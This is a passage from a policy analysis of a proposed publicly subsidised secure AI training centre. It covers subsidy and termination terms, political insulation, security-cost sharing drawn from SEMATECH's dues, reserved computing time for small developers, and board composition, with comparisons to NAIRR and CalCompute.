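If F is $500 million and c is $50 million, the government pays $250 million with five developers, $100 million with eight and nothing with ten. A subsidy based on this formula would end only when there were enough developers to cover F. A subsidy that ended after five years, however many developers had joined, might leave five developers paying $100 million each for security, twice what they could afford.

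The formula also raises the government's cost when developers leave. If two of eight left, the government would owe another $100 million just as the centre was starting to look like a failure. Congress would probably want to cap the subsidy, and once the subsidy reached that cap, the centre would have to cut costs or find another customer.

### Time to finish a training run

A termination clause should let a new government end the programme without destroying work under way. Once the government gives notice, the centre could stop accepting new training runs, finish those in progress and help developers move their models elsewhere.

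Moving the models could take longer than training them. Sending the weights out through the deliberately slow connection described earlier takes 231 days. If notice came just after a 90-day training run began, finishing the run and moving the weights would take 321 days, so even six months' notice would be too short. Guards could carry encrypted drives to another site much faster, but the contract would have to set out the procedure in advance. The developer would also need somewhere secure to take them, which may be the harder problem if no comparable site exists.

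The centre should also have a reserve to cover the notice period before the first developer moves in, because federal officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not provided. If the centre received $250 million a year in public money, 11 months' notice would require a reserve of about $230 million. Critics might call that much unspent money a slush fund. A rule returning whatever was left to the Treasury would answer part of that criticism.

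A government can declare a contract void, as the US government did with Natcast's, so the notice period should also be set in statute. The operator's legal standing would still matter, because developers would need someone with clear authority to run the computers during the notice period.

### Protection from politics

Voters should be able to change how the government spends their money, but developers will not use a centre that each new administration can immediately redesign. Lutnick complained that Natcast's agreement was too hard to end, and the strongest support for his complaint was the agreement's ten-year length, which is longer than two presidential terms.

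Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change SEMATECH's research programme, according to GAO, but kept control of the consortium's yearly funding. It also asked GAO to review the consortium every year. Congress could therefore decide whether SEMATECH deserved more money without choosing its projects.

An AI centre could follow the same principle by protecting each training run without guaranteeing the programme's future. A new administration that wanted to close the centre would have to wait less than a year. Developers with longer plans could still lose access, and some would stay away for that reason. But this limited protection is easier to defend than a ten-year guarantee.

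Decisions about which developers get computing time need more protection from political influence than the total budget does. If political appointees make those decisions, they can reward companies they like and exclude their critics. Congress could decide how much time to fund, and a panel whose members serve fixed terms and have no financial interest in the developers could decide who gets it. The government would still need a way to exclude a company for a genuine security reason, but it would have to give its grounds in writing and let the company appeal.

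### Fees without a minimum

SEMATECH could have charged 1 percent of sales, up to the same $15 million maximum, without a minimum payment. The table shows the effect on four companies. The last column covers the four years members had to commit to.

| Yearly chip sales | Actual dues | Dues with no minimum | Saving over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | $200,000 | $3.2 million |
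| $50 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $2 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | $15 million | None |

Without the $1 million minimum, the smallest company's dues would have fallen from 5 percent of its sales to 1 percent, and SEMATECH might not have lost any money. Ten such companies paying $200,000 each would have contributed $2 million, as much as two companies paying the minimum. The minimum would have raised more only if at least three of the ten had been willing to pay it. Lower dues would not have brought in every small company, because members would still have had to spare engineers.

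An AI centre could create a similar barrier by dividing its security costs equally. Suppose four large developers each buy $600 million of computing time a year, a small one buys $100 million, and security for the whole centre costs $500 million.

| | Computing time | Equal share of security | Share by computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $100 million | $100 million | $20 million |
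| Each large developer | $600 million | $100 million | $120 million |

Splitting the security cost equally doubles the small developer's bill, while charging by computing time adds 20 percent to every developer's bill. Under the second method, each large developer pays $20 million more than under an equal split, about 3 percent of its total bill. Its share of the security cost is still far below the $500 million it might cost to protect a site alone. The method fails if the large developers don't need the centre, because the small one cannot pay for all of the security.

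### Reserving time for small developers

Affordable prices do not help small developers if larger customers have booked all the processors. If a centre that could complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days reserved a fifth of its processors for small developers, one developer using that whole share would need 450 days for the same run. If the centre instead reserved all its processors for small developers for a quarter of the year, one of them could finish the run in that time.

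Processors reserved for small developers will stand idle if none is ready to use them. The centre could avoid much of this by selling any time still unclaimed 60 days beforehand. It would also need a careful definition of a small developer. An AI start-up may have few sales but billions of dollars from investors, so total spending on computing is a better test than sales. The test should count spending by parent companies and major partners, or a large developer could claim the reserved time through a subsidiary.

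The existing programmes would do little for a start-up that wants to train an AI product. Empire AI serves its member institutions. The Senate's NAIRR bill would admit certain small businesses with federal research funding, which would leave out most companies that rely on private investors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the House bill would expand access for small businesses (MacKenzie, in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*), but research access is different from months of use of a large, secure computer.

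Published rules would make favouritism easier to detect. California's law requires CalCompute's planners to recommend a process for choosing users and projects, and the Senate bill would require public reports on NAIRR's progress and available resources. A secure centre for companies would have to be more careful about what it published, because competitors could learn from a public calendar when a developer planned to train its next model. It could publish its prices, its criteria and the total hours given to small and large developers, but delay publishing details of individual runs.

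### Who sits on the board

Board seats would give small developers a say before the rules were set. NAIRR's new operations centre plans a forum for users, which can advise but has no stated power to decide. SEMATECH's suppliers shared one vote. An AI centre might give three seats to large developers, three to small ones and three to people with no financial interest in either, so that no group had a majority. Such a board could deadlock, and GAO thought SEMATECH worked well because its members led it. The developers could therefore keep control of technical standards, where their knowledge matters most, while the whole board set fees and access rules.

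Under California's law, a more varied group would plan CalCompute. Its 14 members would include four representatives of universities and national laboratories, three of labour organisations, three of public interest groups, and four technology experts. Neither large AI companies nor small developers are guaranteed a seat. One state official would appoint eight members, a majority, so the group would depend more on that official than on any company.

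Those rules have not taken effect because there has been no appropriation. The group now preparing CalCompute's report formed the consortium through its own contacts, with the state agency's approval.
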